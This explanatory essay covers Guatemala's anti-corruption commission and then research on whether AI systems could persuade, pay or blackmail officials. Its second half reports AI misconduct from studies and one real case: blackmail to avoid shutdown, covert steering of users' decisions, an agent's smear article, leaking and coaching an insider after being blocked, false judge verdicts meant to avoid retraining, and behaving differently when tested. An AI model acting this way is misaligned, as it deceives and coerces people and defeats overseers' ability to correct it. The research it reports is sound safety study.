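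In April 2015 the commission and the attorney general, Thelma Aldana, exposed a customs fraud called La Línea ("the line"), named after the phone number importers called to arrange a discount. According to investigators, importers paid the treasury about 40 percent of the duty they owed, paid the network about 30 percent, and kept the rest. Both the importers and the network gained, so neither had a reason to report the fraud. Investigators instead tapped tens of thousands of calls, in which people referred to superiors as "the one" and "the two". Prosecutors said these were President Otto Pérez Molina and Vice President Roxana Baldetti.

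Crowds filled the capital's central square on Saturdays for months. Baldetti resigned in May. On September 1 every member of congress who was present voted to strip Pérez Molina of his immunity, and he resigned the next day and went to jail. La Línea depended on money and on protection from the top of the government, not on violence, and it collapsed once that protection failed.

### How many murders did it prevent?

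Trejo and Nieto-Matiz (2023), in *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution*, estimate that the commission and its Guatemalan partners prevented between 20,000 and 30,000 murders from 2008 to 2019. The murder rate fell from 46.7 to 25 per 100,000 people in that period, while the commission and its partners dismantled more than 70 criminal structures.

Their method, synthetic control, compares Guatemala with a weighted average of other countries, chosen so that its murder rate resembled Guatemala's before 2008. It treats the gap between the two in later years as the effect. The result can depend heavily on which countries are included and how much weight each gets. Murder rates in neighbouring Honduras and El Salvador soared in those years, so giving either a large weight would make Guatemala look much better.

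Other estimates made in the same way are very different. The Monkey Cage's *Central Americans are fleeing violence. Guatemala's judicial reform model could help* (2018) reports a reduction of just over 4,500 murders between 2007 and 2017. An earlier draft by Trejo and Nieto-Matiz, *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence through Internationalized Prosecution* (2019), put the figure above 18,000. The 2023 range works out at roughly 1,700 to 2,500 murders prevented a year, in a country that had about 4,400 in 2017. All three estimates show a reduction, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

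Trejo and Nieto-Matiz consider other explanations, but poverty, inequality and similar conditions did not change much, and Mexican cartels were moving into Guatemala, which should have raised the murder rate. The researchers suggest that prosecutions broke up murder-for-hire gangs, discouraged officials from working with criminals and made the government less likely to use soldiers against crime. But a synthetic control estimate also includes the effects of anything else that improved in Guatemala after 2008, including local policing and prosecution, which might have improved without the commission.

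IBI Consultants points out that 98 percent of crimes still went unpunished in 2018, about the same as in 2002. This makes it less likely that ordinary killers had become afraid of the courts, though it isn't a fair test of a commission that pursued a small number of powerful networks. The murder rate also stayed low after the commission left. The commission's effects may have lasted, or something else may have caused part of the fall.

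### Who could shut them down

Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won Guatemala's presidency after the La Línea scandal with the slogan "neither corrupt nor a thief". In 2017 prosecutors charged his brother and son with fraud, and the commission asked congress to lift Morales's immunity over undeclared campaign money. He tried to expel the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, a Colombian prosecutor, but the constitutional court stopped him. In August 2018 he announced he would not renew the commission's mandate, then barred Velásquez from returning to the country. International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, reports that European donors and Guatemalan civil society condemned these moves as protecting the elite. The commission closed in September 2019.

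The commission's basic weakness was that every two years it needed the consent of a president it might be investigating. Pérez Molina had renewed its mandate a week after La Línea became public, under heavy pressure from Washington and protesters. Morales faced less pressure, because the Trump administration did little to defend the commission. In Hong Kong, the governor had the power to close the ICAC, but nobody had accused him of taking bribes. Italian politicians could not simply dismiss Falcone, because judges there govern themselves, but his own colleagues managed to sideline him.

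Guatemalan officials then used the law against people who had worked on corruption cases. Consuelo Porras, whom Morales had appointed attorney general in 2018, dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, the head of the special anti-corruption unit, in July 2021. He fled the country within hours and said he had been investigating President Alejandro Giammattei. Virginia Laparra, another prosecutor from the unit, spent almost two years in jail after reporting a judge she suspected of leaking secret information. Dozens of prosecutors, judges and lawyers went into exile, including Aldana and Miguel Ángel Gálvez, the judge who had sent Pérez Molina to trial. In 2025 Guatemalan prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for Velásquez.

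Sicily's bosses used half a tonne of explosives to kill Falcone, whereas Guatemala's officials got rid of the people investigating them through dismissals, criminal complaints and pre-trial detention. Dal Bó and colleagues count this kind of legal harassment as a punishment. It required no gunmen, but only people who controlled the prosecution service could use it so freely.

Some of the commission's cases still led to convictions. In December 2022 a court convicted Pérez Molina and Baldetti over La Línea and sentenced each to 16 years. Pérez Molina pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering in another case in 2023 and left prison on bail in January 2024. Judges have closed or weakened many other cases, often after the original prosecutors had gone.

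Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, won the presidency in 2023, and Porras's office spent months trying to overturn the result. Once in office, he could not dismiss her because a 2016 reform allowed the removal of an attorney general only after a criminal conviction. The reform was meant to protect prosecutors like Aldana from presidents like Morales. Porras's second term ran to May 2026. A new attorney general can drop the charges against the exiles, but persuading witnesses to come forward will be harder because they have seen what happened to the prosecutors who promised to protect them.

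## Experiments on whether AI systems can persuade, pay or blackmail people

Guatemala's officials drove out the people investigating them without gunmen, but they controlled the prosecution service. A misaligned AI system would have neither gunmen nor prosecutors, though it could still try to persuade an official, pay him or threaten to expose him. Researchers have studied versions of all three since 2025, mostly with paid volunteers or fictional people.

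### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

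| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| AI systems | About 13 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The AI systems won mostly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human's typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and volunteers mostly could not tell them apart.

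AI was also more persuasive when small sums of money were at stake. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the volunteers again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The AI system's effect on donations had disappeared by the time the researchers offered a second bonus. This is a serious problem for a party that needs votes next year, but it may matter less to a group that needs a minister to stay persuaded only until he signs something.

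The volunteers had also agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because people can't be made to sit through a chatbot's argument.

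In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found almost none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7 percent of them. But officials are easier to reach than voters, because their job includes listening to people who want something.

An AI system could also manipulate an official who asks it for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarizes the published version, these advisers shifted preferences towards the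 worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of the people they misled still called them helpful.

The covert chatbot in the eight-week study had almost no effect, while these covert advisers had a large one. The most likely reason is that people in the eight-week study already had an opinion and hadn't asked for help, whereas the others were choosing among options they had just seen for the first time. An official comparing five bids for a road contract is more like the second group. But he also has colleagues, rules and more than a few minutes to decide, so the effect on him would probably be smaller than 38 points.

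### Blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of AI systems running a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the system down and that he was having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to expose him. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers saw the consistency across companies as a sign of a fundamental risk, but acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm.

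An anonymous commenter on a later incident put the objection more bluntly, calling such experiments "advertisements disguised as research". Anthropic's own researchers offered a more interesting criticism in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character in science fiction would. If so, the result is weaker evidence of a settled aim, though the blackmail could do an executive much the same harm.

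Anthropic then used training to reduce the behaviour. Training a model on thousands of examples of an assistant declining similar temptations cut its misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent of runs. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values cut it to about 3 percent. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

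A perfect score on a blackmail test can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios resembling a test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than a later model without that training. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signals that it was being tested.

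All of these experiments measure whether a model will attempt blackmail. They don't measure whether the blackmail would work, because the executive was fictional and could not respond as a real target might, for example by calling the police.

In a real case in February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to a widely used piece of software, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code. The agent researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes this as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software. He thinks nobody told it to do this, though the person who had set it up and left it running later came forward. The attack failed. Shambaugh published the whole story himself, and the agent apologized. He believes the same approach would work today on somebody with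 more to hide.

An AI system that has no real secrets to use against an official could invent some. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI systems could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. But the people they had misled put little of the theory into the practice social media posts they then wrote, which is a fairly serious limit because a smear has to spread to hurt an official. A later correction also reversed the effect on their beliefs.

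### Recruiting an insider

Lynch and colleagues also tested a scenario that is closer to co-optation than blackmail is. They made Claude Opus 4.5 an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, where it found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude raised the matter internally, and the leadership told it to drop the subject. After the result came out, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, kept her informed and helped word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. It also told her more than once that she didn't have to act and might lose her job.

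The employee kept her post and used her access for the assistant's purpose, which is nearly the definition of co-optation. The assistant had no money and made no threats. Its cause was good and the employee already agreed with it, which would not be true of most approaches to officials. Another AI system played the employee, so the episode can't show how a frightened person would behave.

The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching. They did count how often models leaked confidential material themselves, and the worst of 13 models did so in 3 of 20 runs. They searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

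In another staged case, a board member asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for help in winning a colleague's vote. The model found a confidential personnel file about the colleague and drafted a message that hinted at its contents in deniable terms. Here the model was helping a human blackmailer, which may be a more immediate danger to officials than a model acting on its own, since a cartel could use the same help.

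### Paying people

AI agents can already hire people, though not very well. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs and pay whoever does them. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported that the site claimed more than 70,000 workers when only 83 profiles were visible. A $40 errand to a post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (2026) reported that the site had hundreds of thousands of people by March.

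The company now describes live projects, including data collection and a laundromat managed by an AI system, on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. People planning crimes have usually had to find helpers through slow and risky channels. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) warns that marketplaces where AI agents hire people remove much of that difficulty. Fixing a trial is much harder than running errands, however.

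AI agents also have a mixed record of handling money. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money at first, then made a profit after the team gave it a better model and better tools. It also sold tungsten cubes below cost after an employee asked for one. A policeman who can haggle with a drug trafficker would presumably out-bargain an agent like this, and in models of bribery, an official who can name his price takes most of the gain.

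### What writers on AI risk expect

The idea that an AI system would work through people predates these experiments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that would let an AI recruit human supporters and influence what states do. Holden Karnofsky's essay on how AI could defeat humanity describes AIs winning allies through deception, blackmail and sincere promises, including a promise to treat their helpers well once the AIs are in charge. In Chris Said's comparison with El Chapo, the AI has a loyal employee.

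Tadepalli summarizes the worry as an AI that convinces humans to act for it before it can act in the world itself, and doubts that laboratory results show an AI could do this. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a narrower possibility, that a misaligned system might sway its auditors. Unlike most audiences, auditors have to read what the system writes, so it doesn't have to win their attention.

### An AI system compared with a cartel

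The Cali cartel could put about $6 million into a presidential campaign. An AI system would start with whatever money its users had entrusted to it and would have to earn or steal the rest. Lower-ranking officials cost much less to bribe. Judge Wilson, for example, acquitted a murderer for $10,000. But an AI that couldn't frighten anyone couldn't use threats to bring down the price.

The Cali cartel needed a payroll and account books, which prosecutors later obtained, while an AI system could keep its records in a form nobody thinks to search for. But a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can record everything the system writes, which no police force could do with the Rodríguez brothers, who led the cartel. An AI agent running on a private computer is much harder to trace, though.

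An official would find an AI's promises hard to believe, because he would know that its makers might switch it off or replace it before the second payment. The promise of later good treatment that Karnofsky describes resembles a Taliban letter of pardon, which was worth having only to someone who expected the Taliban to win. If officials came to believe that AI systems would soon run everything, the promise might suddenly become persuasive, as the Taliban's did for Afghan commanders in 2021. Nothing suggests that many officials believe this now.

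Threats raise a similar problem, because an AI in hiding can't easily claim responsibility for a punishment. But nobody can imprison it, so a victim's complaint is less of a risk to it than to a human blackmailer, though the complaint might get it shut down.

An AI could find willing officials as a broker does, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once, but vouching for a deal depends on standing. Wilson, for example, took the money from a close friend. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined undisclosed AI accounts from a discontinued experiment on Reddit and warn that real and simulated standing are becoming harder to tell apart. That may be true among strangers online, but a judge about to commit a crime would probably want to know whom he is dealing with.

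An AI system could most clearly do better than a cartel at collecting compromising material. The Cali cartel had to tap telephones, but people voluntarily give AI assistants access to their email, files and calendars, so an assistant in a government office would see a great deal without breaking in. However, as convincing fakes become common, a guilty official can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake than Montesinos could.

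### Would it need hired force?

One argument that an AI would need armed force to corrupt officials is that those who refuse could otherwise report it safely. An official who refuses a cartel and reports it may be killed, while one who does the same to an AI may be commended, and investigators will start looking for the AI. The risk of a report grows with the number of officials approached. If one official in twenty would report an approach, the chance that 50 approaches pass without a report is about 8 percent. Armed groups discourage such reports, and every cartel and mafia that corrupted officials on a large scale was armed.

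An AI that hired gunmen would need some way to stop them from taking the money and disappearing, or from testifying, as Marielle Franco's killer did against the men who hired him. Cartels use other gunmen to prevent this. An AI with no way to punish people could not enforce its deal with the first gunmen it hired. Violence would also attract far more police attention than a quiet bribe.

Persuasion is part of the argument that co-opting officials doesn't require force. In the bribery model of Dal Bó and colleagues, an unarmed group must pay an official the full cost of doing the favour, say 10. An adviser who convinces him that the favour is harmless, or even right, lowers that cost. If it falls to 3, a bribe of 3 is enough, and if it falls to zero, he needs no bribe. Robert Cooley did something like this when he told Wilson that the evidence against Harry Aleman was weak. Unlike a bribed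 official, a deceived one doesn't know he has done anything wrong, so he has nothing to confess and may sincerely defend the decision.

An AI might also find allies among other AI systems. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge whether another Claude had obeyed its operator, in cases where it had refused, for example, to help with mass surveillance. When the instructions said that an honest verdict would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a false verdict 74 percent of the time. When they said that a false verdict would be used that way instead, it gave one 3 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models care about, and stricter instructions greatly reduced the number of false verdicts. But the judges gave them without payment or threats, much as policemen in a *milícia* don't need bribes to leave each other alone.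 As governments and companies use AI systems for more of their checking, an AI would have fewer human officials to win over.

### What nobody has tested

No experiment has tested whether an AI system can co-opt a real official. The volunteers in the persuasion studies risked losing at most a £1 bonus, while a judge who takes a bribe risks prison. The staged blackmail had no human victim, and an AI system played the employee who posted the assistant's question. Experiments cannot fully close this gap, because offering a real judge a bribe would be a crime.

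Even if one AI system could move a stranger's opinion by 13 points, pay $40 for an errand and sometimes threaten a fictional executive, that would not show it could get a customs officer to ignore a container. The officer would have weeks to change his mind, and colleagues who might notice. But the experiments could also understate the danger, because most officials in New York and Cali became entangled through relationships that lasted several years, and none of the experiments followed a relationship for that long.

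Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence by having serving officials who consent handle simulated contracts with an AI adviser that has a hidden aim, then measuring how many notice the aim and how many report it. The reporting rate matters most, because an unarmed system has little protection against a single honest official. Until someone measures that rate, there is no good basis for putting a number on this risk. The lack of known cases is not a good basis either, because successful bargains seldom come to light and AI systems may never have tried.
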